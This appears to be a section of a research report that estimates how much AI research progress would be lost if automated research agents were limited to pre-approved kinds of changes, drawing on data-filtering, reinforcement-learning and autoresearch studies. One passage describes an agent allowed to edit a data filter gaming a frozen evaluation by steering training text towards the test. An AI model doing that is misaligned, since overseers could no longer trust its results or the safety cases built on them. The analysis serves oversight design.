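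### Filtering at larger scale

Most modern corpora depend on a filter. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. An engineer collects a small set of good documents and trains a simple classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages. The engineer then uses the classifier to score every page in the crawl and keeps the top-scoring fraction. Nait Saada and colleagues found that this works mainly by discarding pages typical of the ordinary set, rather than by finding pages that resemble the good set. Models trained on the filtered pages could beat models trained on the good set.

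How much to keep depends on the training budget. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already argued that a filter's threshold should not be chosen without regard to compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study done at Apple, tested this on language models. It ranks documents by similarity to benchmark questions, and keeping the best tenth gave a 4.7× gain over unfiltered data. At 10²⁰ FLOP the best choice was to keep the top 3 percent of the text. At 10²³ FLOP it was the top 30 percent. The fitted rule is

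*F* = 4×10⁻⁵ · *C*^0.25

where *F* is the percentage to keep and *C* is training compute in FLOP. Taken literally, the rule reaches 100 percent at about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the largest current runs. The study did not train at anything near that scale, and it warns that another formula may fit better there. Its "unfiltered" text had also been through a first round of cleaning.

For the raw crawl, filtering stops helping much later. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on small samples of Common Crawl, with and without filters. They repeated the text many times during training and compared the lowest loss each version could reach, however much compute that took. On their smallest sample, the unfiltered text gave the worst results at first, but the best once the model had at least 330 million parameters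 and trained for long enough. Such models even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order.

Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and predict that training on unfiltered data will beat using one standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute they estimate for today's largest pretraining runs, so filters should remain useful for some years. But the gain from a filter probably shrinks as compute budgets grow, which is unusual for a gain that depends on scale.

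This doesn't show that 12× is too high for large models. A well-balanced run at 10¹⁹ FLOP uses roughly 6 or 7 billion tokens, so the 9 billion in OpenWebText were enough for Patel and Han's largest models. A frontier model would have to be trained on the same text more than a thousand times. At that scale, a newer corpus would help mostly because it is larger, and the experiment couldn't measure that benefit.

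Past gains in data quality may also be a poor guide to future ones. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that filtering and expert demonstrations only raise data towards the level of the best human work. Going beyond that level is harder because better examples have to be constructed from scratch. The essay predicts that this will slow progress but not stop it, though it says the effect may be small if progress hasn't slowed in areas already near the best human level.

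### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Patel and Han add that many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment did not cover. The version behind current reasoning models needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with tests. Training starts from a pretrained model, often after some practice on written examples of reasoning, and then repeats a short cycle:

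1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, working through intermediate steps before it answers.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts becomes less likely.

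If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each successful attempt gets a score of +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on a model that already solves some of the problems, which is one reason it came after years of progress in pretraining.

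OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve linking training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute that corresponds to o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the result was about 9×.

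Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and two companies' models, the central estimate of the gain is about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20 percent more training compute than their predecessors.

Part of the 10× comes from the much longer text that reasoning models write before they answer. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain (on a log scale) to training and half to thinking time, or roughly 3× each. Extended thinking multiplied the model's output by 10 to 20, so users must pay for that extra text with every question to get the 3× from thinking time.

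The estimate also assumes that each pair of models differs only in reasoning training. Ho and Berg doubt this for some pairs and say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have had other improvements. They are right to call the result highly uncertain. The evidence that reasoning training helps is much stronger than the evidence for how much it helps, since only about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement.

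### The acceleration in 2024

If reasoning training helped this much, overall progress should have sped up when it arrived. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows roughly that speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the rate went from about 8 points a year to about 15.

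The break comes five months before o1-preview, so the dates don't match perfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection about a different measure, the length of tasks that models can complete. It puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning also follow that trend.

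Epoch AI's later index data support the objection. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by less than 2 points in the 13 months to April 2024 and by about 10 points in the next 11 months, so reasoning training can't be the whole cause of the acceleration. Larger training runs probably explain part of the faster rise, and better data may explain more of it.

The gain from reinforcement learning still looks like the largest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted later results. On three of four measures, two lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth uses an unusual set of coding tasks that allows five attempts and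 no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### Why efficiency figures fit reinforcement learning badly

A gain of 10× is more than the 3.7× that Patel and Han measured for six years of changes to model recipes. At 1.24× a year, recipe changes would take almost 11 years to match it. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different benchmarks and scales, but a large difference is not surprising. A refinement to pretraining helps a model learn the same thing from the same text with less compute, while reinforcement learning changes what the model learns. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting a common mistake when it is the likely next phrase, but a checker rewards only the correct answer. The model's own attempts also supply new training material in every round, so reinforcement learning doesn't depend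 on finding more human text.

Byrnes goes a little too far in refusing to count this kind of training as efficiency, because a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it, and the difference in compute is real. But the compute-equivalent gain is much less informative here than it would be for a new optimizer. It varies with the task, from almost nothing on some writing tests to a large gain in mathematics. A very large gain may also refer to a model that nobody could train, because, as Ho and Berg point out, there isn't enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

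Measures based on loss are even worse at capturing gains from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not train a model to predict web pages, and it may make the model slightly worse at this while greatly improving its mathematics. A loss-based estimate would then show the most important advance of 2024 as a slight decline. A single multiplier also describes only the initial jump. If the trend afterwards is two to three times as steep, the value of having adopted the method keeps growing.

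An estimate of lost research speed based only on pretraining shares therefore omits a large, poorly measured gain. Including it at 10× would be better than omitting it, though the true figure for a given task could be several times higher or lower.

### Data filters and the bounds

Data work is easier to measure and may also be easier to automate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that many past improvements in corpora look like things automated researchers could simply test. An agent can propose a filter, train a small model on the data it keeps, check the score and try again. The finding that classifier filters don't select what their designers expected supports his view, since it suggests that testing has been a better guide than theory. If Greenblatt is right, data progress could speed up a lot once agents do the work, provided that the bounds allow it.

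Whether the bounds allow a change to data filtering depends on how the developer describes the change. The percentage of text to keep is a number, so an agent could change it under settings-only bounds. Choosing between two published filters is a menu change. Writing a new classifier requires module bounds with the data filter as the open module. Replacing the good documents used to train the classifier is harder to categorize, because the code stays the same and only an input file changes, so an engineer could reasonably call it a setting.

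However, the effects are not always routine. The Apple study filtered the same pool of text with the same method and changed only the benchmark that the documents had to resemble. Models scored 48.8 percent on a trivia quiz when their training text was chosen to resemble that quiz, and 15.6 percent when it was chosen to resemble a test of everyday common sense. A safety case might assume that a model knows little about a dangerous subject, and a new list of example documents could make that assumption false without any change to the architecture or optimizer.

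Freezing the evaluation doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent that may edit the data filter can still raise its score by steering the training text towards the test. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the filter aimed at ten standard benchmarks gave the best results on those ten but came third on 39 others, behind a filter aimed at those 39 and an ordinary quality filter. Small experiments are also misleading here, since the best filter for a small run is too strict for a large one.

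A developer could deal with some of this by pre-approving filters only within limits, such as a fixed list of subjects to exclude and a second set of benchmarks that the agent never sees. The agent could then still do most of the empirical work Greenblatt describes. If the developer instead sent every new filter to human review, the agent could not make the kinds of changes behind a much larger part of past progress without that review. In Patel and Han's experiment, this part would be at least half of the log gains if most of the data gain came from filtering.

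## Which past advances the bounds would have admitted

Estimating lost speed from the shares of past gains requires deciding which advances each grade of bounds would have admitted. Suppose agents had done all the research since 2012 and reviewers had refused every out-of-bounds change. An advance counts as admitted if the agents could have made it in the pipeline as it stood just before. This is an extreme case, because human researchers would have kept inventing things and reviewers would have approved some out-of-bounds changes.

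The table sorts nine advances this way. The gains come from experiments with different baselines and scales, so multiplying them would give a meaningless total.

| Advance | Settings-only | Menu | Module | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | Yes, if a switch exists | Yes | If the optimizer is open | under 1.05× |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | Yes | Yes | No, if all other settings are fixed | 3.7× at 2023 compute |
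| SwiGLU | No | If listed | If the layer code is open | 1.17× |
| Rotary positions | No | If listed | If the attention code is open | 1.44× |
| Muon optimizer | No | If listed | If the optimizer is open | 2× (one commenter's guess) |
| Mixture of experts | No | If listed | If the layer code is open | 2× to 7× |
| Learned data filter | Only its threshold | If listed | If the data filter is open | part of 12× for better corpora |
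| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | No | If listed | Only if a similar stage exists | 10× (1× to 100×) |
| Transformer | No | If listed | If the whole architecture is open | 352× at 2023 compute |

Settings-only bounds would have admitted two of the nine advances. Menu bounds would have admitted all nine eventually, but the delay for the other seven would have depended on how soon someone added them to the list.

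A strict version of module bounds would have excluded the Chinchilla rebalancing, even though module bounds sound looser than settings-only bounds. The rebalancing changed the model's size and the amount of training text together, and an agent allowed to change anything in the optimizer but nothing else could have changed neither. A sensible developer would let the agent change ordinary settings as well.

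Opening only one module to changes can also fail when an advance needs a second change to work. Gundlach and colleagues note that many of the best LSTMs were trained with plain gradient descent, but they found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer with that optimizer at batch sizes above 128. An agent in 2016 that could rewrite the architecture but had to keep plain gradient descent might have invented the transformer and then discarded it because it trained badly.

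Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the hardest advance to classify, because it adds a stage of training. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the Chinese company's models, describes how the reasoning model R1-Zero was made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, with no supervised examples and no change to pretraining. A company that already used reinforcement learning to fit its chatbot to human preferences could have come close to this method by replacing a single module, the program that assigns rewards. But that program also scores the model's answers, so a cautious developer might treat it as part of the frozen evaluation, in which case the bounds would have blocked what was probably the largest advance of 2024.

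Adding the method to the approved list early would not have helped much either. It needs a base model that already solves some of the problems, and Forethought suspects that it works very poorly below a certain scale. A developer that removed components from its list after one failed small test could lose methods like this one.

### Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations

Those nine advances are mostly famous, which makes them a biased sample. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers a less selective list. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in either of two open models with detailed documentation, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. The list includes innovations regardless of how often they were cited.

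Barnett wanted to know whether limiting researchers' compute would slow algorithmic progress. For each innovation he studied, he estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments and the capacity of the hardware. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would still have allowed about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically.

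Barnett sorted his entries by subject, such as architecture or data. Sorting them by the kind of permission an agent would have needed takes some judgment, but gives roughly this:

| Kind of change | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the pipeline already has | 3 | Chinchilla and Llama 3 scaling laws, a constant in the rotary position encoding |
| Borderline settings | 2 | High-quality data at the end of a run, DeepSeek's retest of training on text with gaps |
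| New component or data step | 17 | RMSNorm, AdamW, removal of duplicate lines, 8-bit arithmetic |
| New architecture | 1 | Transformer |
| Same mathematics, run more efficiently | 13 | FlashAttention, splitting a model across chips |

Settings-only bounds would have admitted three to five of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, or 8 to 14 percent. This count gives the transformer the same weight as a tokenizer library, and Barnett leaves measuring the gain from each innovation to future work. His list also omits failed ideas, closed models and everything after pretraining.

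The 13 entries in the last row change how the hardware does the calculation but leave the resulting model the same apart from rounding. They save time, though estimates in FLOP mostly don't capture them. Byrnes reports that the original FlashAttention made some training setups about three times as fast.

Such changes pose little risk to a safety case about how a model reasons. A developer could therefore pre-approve any rewrite whose outputs match those of the old code on the same inputs. The check would take little computation because, as Barnett points out, validating mathematically identical methods doesn't require a large training run, though it may require a lot of hardware for a short time. Settings-only bounds with this addition would have admitted 16 to 18 of the 36 entries in the catalogue. Limits on model size would still matter, because faster code lets a developer train a larger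 model in the same time.

### How much of the 2012–2023 gain survives

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues gives the sizes of the gains, which Barnett's catalogue does not. If a rule would have admitted a gain of *G* out of the total of 3,360×, its share of log gains is log(*G*)/log(3,360), and its yearly rate over the eleven years is *G* to the power 1/11.

| What the bounds admit | Gain kept | Share of log gains | Gain per year |
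|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing only | 3.7× | 16% | 1.13× |
| Everything except the transformer | at most 9.6× | 28% | 1.23× |
| Rebalancing and the transformer | about 1,300× | 88% | 1.9× |
| Everything | 3,360× | 100% | 2.1× |

The top row corresponds to settings-only bounds, and the learning-rate schedule would add almost nothing to it. The second row corresponds to a generous menu of approved changes that never included the transformer. It is marked "at most" because the agents would have had to find or adopt every refinement to reach that limit.

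These estimates of the loss are counterfactual, and nobody has measured what agents would have done within the bounds. The true loss could be larger, since an agent may not think of a change it is allowed to make. It could also be smaller, since agents barred from one line of research would have worked on another, and human researchers would have made some of the changes the agents couldn't.

The shares are also only as reliable as the reconstruction. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes is a quarter larger or smaller than measured, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the share in the top row ranges from 12 to 21 percent and in the second row from 22 to 37 percent. If mixture of experts gives a gain of 7× instead of the assumed 2×, the 28 percent share rises to 38 percent.

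The starting date makes a much bigger difference. For a developer that already had the transformer in 2017, settings-only bounds would have kept 58 percent of the remaining 9.6× gain on a log scale, or 1.24× a year instead of 1.46×. The loss under the same rule therefore looks severe over eleven years but tolerable over the last six.

But the 58 percent overstates what settings-only bounds would have admitted, because the reconstruction leaves out better data and reinforcement learning. As a crude correction, we can multiply the 9.6× by the 12× that Patel and Han measured for corpora and the 10× that Epoch AI estimated for reasoning models. The share for rebalancing then falls to about 19 percent. The estimates cover different periods, and the 12× comes from small models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of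 3 of one another. If we use 3× for data instead of 12×, the share is about 23 percent.

### A change of settings that took 400 models

Nearly all of the progress that settings-only bounds keep comes from rebalancing, but rebalancing was not routine tuning. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and text should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2 for ten times the compute.

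"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested whether a smaller model trained on more data would outperform Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The smaller model, Chinchilla, used the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

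Kaplan's error had fairly mundane causes. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the old result and then removed its flaws one by one. In the reproduction, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.86. Counting the computation in the network's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one optimizer constant for each model size brought it to about 0.5, in agreement with Hoffmann and colleagues.

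An agent under settings-only bounds could have fixed all of these flaws. Any human team could also have fixed them between 2020 and 2022, yet GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required expensive experiments. Barnett's estimates support the second point, putting the experiments behind Chinchilla at about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as those in the original transformer paper.

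The 3.7× is therefore what settings-only agents would have been allowed to gain, and agents confined to five-minute runs would probably have missed it.

Chinchilla also shows that limiting parameter count may not keep agents from producing a much more capable model. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used no more compute, so neither a size limit nor a compute limit set at Gopher's level would have flagged it, but a limit on training tokens would have.

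### A menu that includes the transformer

Adding the transformer to the approved changes raises the share kept from 16 to 88 percent, even if the agents get none of the later refinements. Much of that increase comes from running the transformer at larger scale after its approval. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at about 77× at 2017 compute levels and 352× at 2023 levels. The two figures use slightly different versions of the transformer, but taken at face value they imply that scaling up the same design gave a further gain of 4.6×, more than the whole gain from rebalancing. The agents would not have needed new permission for this, provided the bounds let models grow.

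One approval can therefore keep producing gains for years, and a restrictive list of approved changes slows research much less if it already includes the designs whose advantage grows with compute. Mixture of experts is probably one of those designs today.

A longer list of approved changes would not have helped much. An approver could have added a hundred activation functions and gained little, since replacing the old one with SwiGLU was worth only 1.17×. Forethought also argues that larger compute budgets open up methods that nobody could have recognised as useful before. If that's right, even a list that covers every useful change at one scale will have gaps at the next, and the gaps will appear faster when compute grows quickly.

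### The age and update rule of the list

Developers take most of the innovations they use from others. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. The true share of in-house work may be lower, because Barnett thinks developers are more likely to cite their own work. A menu that the approvers update from published papers would have admitted the other 12 as they appeared. It would have excluded only what the company's own agents could have invented.

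The publication dates in the catalogue show how quickly a list goes stale. Suppose the approvers had stopped adding to it one, two or three years before each model's release. The list would have contained this many of the innovations the model used:

| Age of the list at release | Llama 3 (24 innovations) | DeepSeek-V3 (17 innovations) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 20 | 11 |
| Two years | 17 | 9 |
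| Three years | 13 | 6 |

Llama 3 would have lost almost nothing under a year-old list of approved changes. Of the four changes missing from the list, two are settings, one is a borderline setting, and the last is a mathematically equivalent way of spreading long texts across chips. DeepSeek-V3 would have lost its mixture-of-experts design, its method for balancing work between experts, and latent attention, which compresses the information stored about earlier tokens.

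Those losses could be large. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million graphics-processor hours to train, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse. The paper attributes part of the difference to latent attention, mixture of experts and lower-precision arithmetic. Because some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, as the paper notes, and the two companies trained on different data, the elevenfold difference is only a loose upper limit on what the new components contributed.

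An agent without the newest component can often use a similar older one. Grouped-query attention, which also saves memory, came out a year before latent attention. Byrnes describes both as steps in a series that began in 2019 with a method that made long inputs practical but lowered quality. He says later versions recovered most of the lost quality. Mixture-of-experts models had also been published by 2021. An agent limited to an outdated list therefore loses the difference between an invention's gain and that of the most similar published method, which is usually much less than the invention's full gain.

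The delay also depends on how often the approvers update the list. If they add published components once a year, a component that appears at a random time is delayed by six months on average. With quarterly updates, the average delay is six weeks. At the efficiency gain of 1.46× a year that was available to transformer developers, a six-month delay requires about 21 percent more compute for the same result, and a six-week delay about 5 percent more. Both figures exclude the time the assessment takes.

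Averages like these suit a steady flow of small refinements. If a component as important as the transformer had been published just after an annual update, the developer would have been at a disadvantage of perhaps 77× for almost a year. A fixed schedule therefore needs an exception for large gains.

A frontier developer also gains less from published papers than DeepSeek did. Barnett's catalogue excludes the closed models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose methods may never be published. A company competing with them can't count on adopting their inventions a few months later, so it depends more on its own. If its agents do most of the inventing, an update rule that accepts only published work would keep their best ideas off the list until a rival published something similar. The company would also need a way for human reviewers to add an agent's invention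 directly.

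## Experiments that compare bounded with open search

The shares calculated from past advances rest on the assumption that agents find everything their bounds permit. Experiments can test this assumption by giving agents the same task with different amounts of freedom. Several of these experiments start from Karpathy's *autoresearch*, a one-file prototype released in March 2026.

The training file holds the network, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines of code. A separate file, which the agent may not change, prepares the data, trains the tokenizer and computes the score. The score is a form of loss called bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. After each five-minute run, the agent keeps its edit only if the new model has a lower score.

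These are loose module bounds, since the one open module includes the architecture, the optimizer and every setting.

### What Karpathy's agent did with its freedom

The agent mostly tuned existing numerical settings. A chart of one run, reproduced by Garry's List, shows 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Nearly all the legible labels describe this kind of change, such as halving the batch size, lengthening the learning rate cooldown, setting the number of layers to nine and shortening the attention windows.

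*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a longer run in which the agent did about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Blockchain News lists some of them, including corrected optimizer constants, a retuned weight-decay schedule and a new initialization. At least one, a scaling factor that sharpens attention, probably needed new code. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, but the changes also helped a 24-layer one. On nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the time Karpathy's nanochat code takes to train a model to GPT-2's level fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

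In a forum discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), Karpathy conceded that without more specific instructions, the agent seems to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in another speedrun project. It did more tuning, but it also wrote two new pieces of architecture that helped, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. He didn't say how much of the improvement came from the new architecture. Since the inspiration was public code, menu bounds with an up-to-date list might have allowed both pieces.

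A few days before the first of these agent records, a change that the public version of autoresearch forbids had given a larger gain. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) credits a contributor with finding that a different corpus, NVIDIA's ClimbMix, cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. That is a 1.37× speedup, compared with 1.22× for the agent's two rounds together. The corpus change therefore accounts for about 61 percent of the combined log gain, close to the two thirds that Patel and Han attributed to data. Karpathy had already tried several other corpora without success, so an agent allowed to swap them might also have needed many attempts. Still, the fixed data file probably slowed this project more than a ban on new architecture would have.

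### Nine search methods on one training file

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing settings-only against module bounds in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave each of nine search methods 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor for the autoresearch task, using a model of about 50 million parameters. They ran every method three times with different random seeds, always starting from Karpathy's default settings, which score about 0.991 bits per byte.

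For the settings-only condition, a program collected every named constant in the training file. It found 14, including the depth, the batch sizes, four learning rates and the pattern of long and short attention windows. Ferreira and colleagues then chose a range for each.

Four of the methods are classical algorithms that use no language model. TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) splits past trials into a better and a worse group and proposes values more typical of the better group. CMA-ES draws values from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the trials that went well. SMAC uses a set of decision trees to predict the scores of untried values. The fourth method picks values at random.

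The language-model methods include two versions of LLAMBO, which uses a model to predict how untried values will score. In another method, an agent reads the trial history and suggests new values for the 14 settings. The same agent can also edit the training file directly, as in Karpathy's original. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The main runs used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model.

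| Search method | May change | Best bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Training file | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
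| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen | Training file | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Training file | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as in its original paper | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later software version | 14 settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent with Qwen | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

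The agent running on Qwen improved the score by 0.0006 when it could change only the 14 settings and by 0.0096, 16 times as much, when it could edit the code. But TPE gained 0.0142 on the same settings, so the agent's small gain there came from choosing values badly. Its consecutive proposals differed by only about a seventh as much as TPE's, and it never got far from the defaults. LLAMBO, by contrast, explored widely but ran out of memory about as often as random search, even though its language model was told which earlier trials had failed.

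Bounds on what an agent may change need not restrict how it picks the new values, so an agent allowed to change only settings could run TPE. The fairer comparison is therefore between the best search available under each kind of bounds, and in that comparison the loss disappears. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770 when it could edit the whole file, and TPE reached 0.9768. This is effectively a tie, since the difference is about a tenth of the spread between TPE's own runs, although Ferreira and colleagues describe the Opus result as falling short of TPE.

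The best result came from Centaur, which searched only within the 14 settings. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, and on 30 percent of trials the language model is given the proposal and the optimizer's current estimates and may replace the proposal. In one successful trial, the model rounded a batch size of 61 up to 64, which suits the hardware, and chose short attention windows throughout to save memory. CMA-ES starts without such information. When Qwen's share of trials rose from the usual 30 percent to 50 percent, Centaur's score improved slightly to 0.9746, but at 80 percent it worsened to 0.9902, about as bad as when Qwen worked alone on the settings.

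However, Centaur's lead is small. One of the three CMA-ES runs reached 0.9741 without a language model. Two Centaur runs averaged 0.9744 when a language model with only 0.8 billion parameters handled a tenth of the trials.

The experiments also did not test Opus 4.6 alone on the 14 settings, or a hybrid that could edit the code. Centaur's lead over the code-editing agent therefore can't be separated into the effect of the bounds and the effect of help from CMA-ES. Ferreira and colleagues suggest pairing CMA-ES with a code-editing agent as future work, and that pair might beat every method in the table. Their language models also had no tools and could not look up papers, which probably hurt the code-editing agent most.

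The list of 14 settings is also a little arbitrary. Karpathy's agent gained from changing the length of the short attention windows and a constant in the rotary position encoding. Both are plain numbers, but the list omits them because they aren't named constants at the top of the file. Part of the advantage of code editing is therefore just access to more settings, which an engineer could easily have exposed.

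### Why five-minute runs favour tuning

Five minutes on one of these processors at ordinary efficiency is roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. A nanochat run that matches GPT-2 uses about 400 times as much compute, and a run at 10²⁵ FLOP uses 100 million times as much. Tuning has several advantages in runs this short.

A five-minute training limit favors any change that fits in more updates, which is why Karpathy's agent kept a halved batch size. But Karpathy himself found that the batch size he had tuned on a 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, and doubling it helped cut the training time from 2.91 hours to 2.76. He then replaced the fixed number with a formula that calculates batch size from depth. If only settings changes had been allowed, he could have doubled the batch size but not added the formula, which was new code.

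The rule for keeping changes also puts new designs at a disadvantage. A new component often starts with slow code and a learning rate chosen for the component it replaces, so it may need several rounds of repair before it improves results. An agent that keeps only immediate improvements will discard it after the first round. A change to the learning rate rarely needs such repair.

The most serious omission is gains that grow with compute, because a five-minute trial measures a gain at only one budget. An agent limited to such trials could not have seen that the transformer's lead over the LSTM would keep growing, or that the Chinchilla rule would outperform Kaplan's in large runs. Conversely, a commenter in the discussion of hopechong's post worried that a number format might speed up the first five minutes but add noise that later stops the model from improving.

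Tuning may also have more room to improve results on small tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that agents could do well on toy training problems without being able to improve the highly optimized algorithms at the frontier. If frontier developers have already tuned their settings well, more of the remaining gain must come from other changes. The tie between TPE and Opus 4.6 is therefore good evidence about small models trained briefly, but quite weak evidence about frontier training.

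### A menu of 108,000 combinations

The largest experiment with a menu of pre-approved changes suggests the opposite about tuning. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 runs in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed systems to recognise collisions in dashcam video. The agents worked for 27 days with up to 16 graphics processors.

Each system starts with a backbone, a pretrained vision network that turns video frames into lists of numbers. A small encoder, trained during the experiment, then combines the frames. The menu had 6 backbones, 5 encoders, 4 pooling methods, 3 loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings, for a total of 108,000 cells. Each cell also had continuous settings such as the learning rate.

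Li grouped 838 of the runs by backbone and encoder. Differences between groups explained 94 percent of the variance in accuracy, leaving 6 percent to differences within groups. If language-model training worked the same way, agents allowed to change only settings would miss nearly all of the possible gains.

The 94 percent depends partly on how many runs the agents spent on each design. When Li took ten runs from every group, the share fell to 50 percent. Most of the effect also comes from the choice of V-JEPA 2, the winning backbone, which had been trained on video. The best system using it reached an average precision of 0.9245. Of the two image-only backbones for which Li gives a score, the larger reached 0.824 and the smaller 0.556, on a dataset where guessing would give about 0.5. Among runs that all used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained 3.5 percent of the variance.

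Choosing a backbone here mostly meant choosing which earlier training run to build on. A developer who trains a language model from scratch has no equivalent choice, so the 94 percent figure doesn't apply to them. But they still can't fix a pipeline built on the wrong component by tuning it.

The data have other problems. Li is the sole author and built the software that ran the agents. For most of the campaign that software had bugs, some of which made it silently ignore the agents' choices. Because of one bug, 8,730 runs were scored on contaminated data. The paper also reports accuracy on two inconsistent scales. The best system scores 0.9245 in the headline results, but in the comparison of search methods the agents pass 0.985 within 50 runs, and Li doesn't explain the difference.

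In that same comparison, 50 random picks from the menu reached only 0.965. This is weaker evidence for the agents than it looks, because they had already completed more than 7,000 runs when Li started counting, after the last bug fix. Li found similar results on the importance of architecture in a second dataset, although a different backbone performed best, but that test used 31 random configurations and no agents.

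The agents went outside the original design space once, when they proposed feeding three backbones into one system. They generated more than 50 variants, and the best ranked tenth overall.

### Earlier searches over architectures

Critics of autoresearch told Kahn or wrote publicly that it repeats AutoML, the older field of automated machine learning. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, a branch of AutoML, was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. He may be right about the methods, but AutoML researchers did learn something about search spaces.

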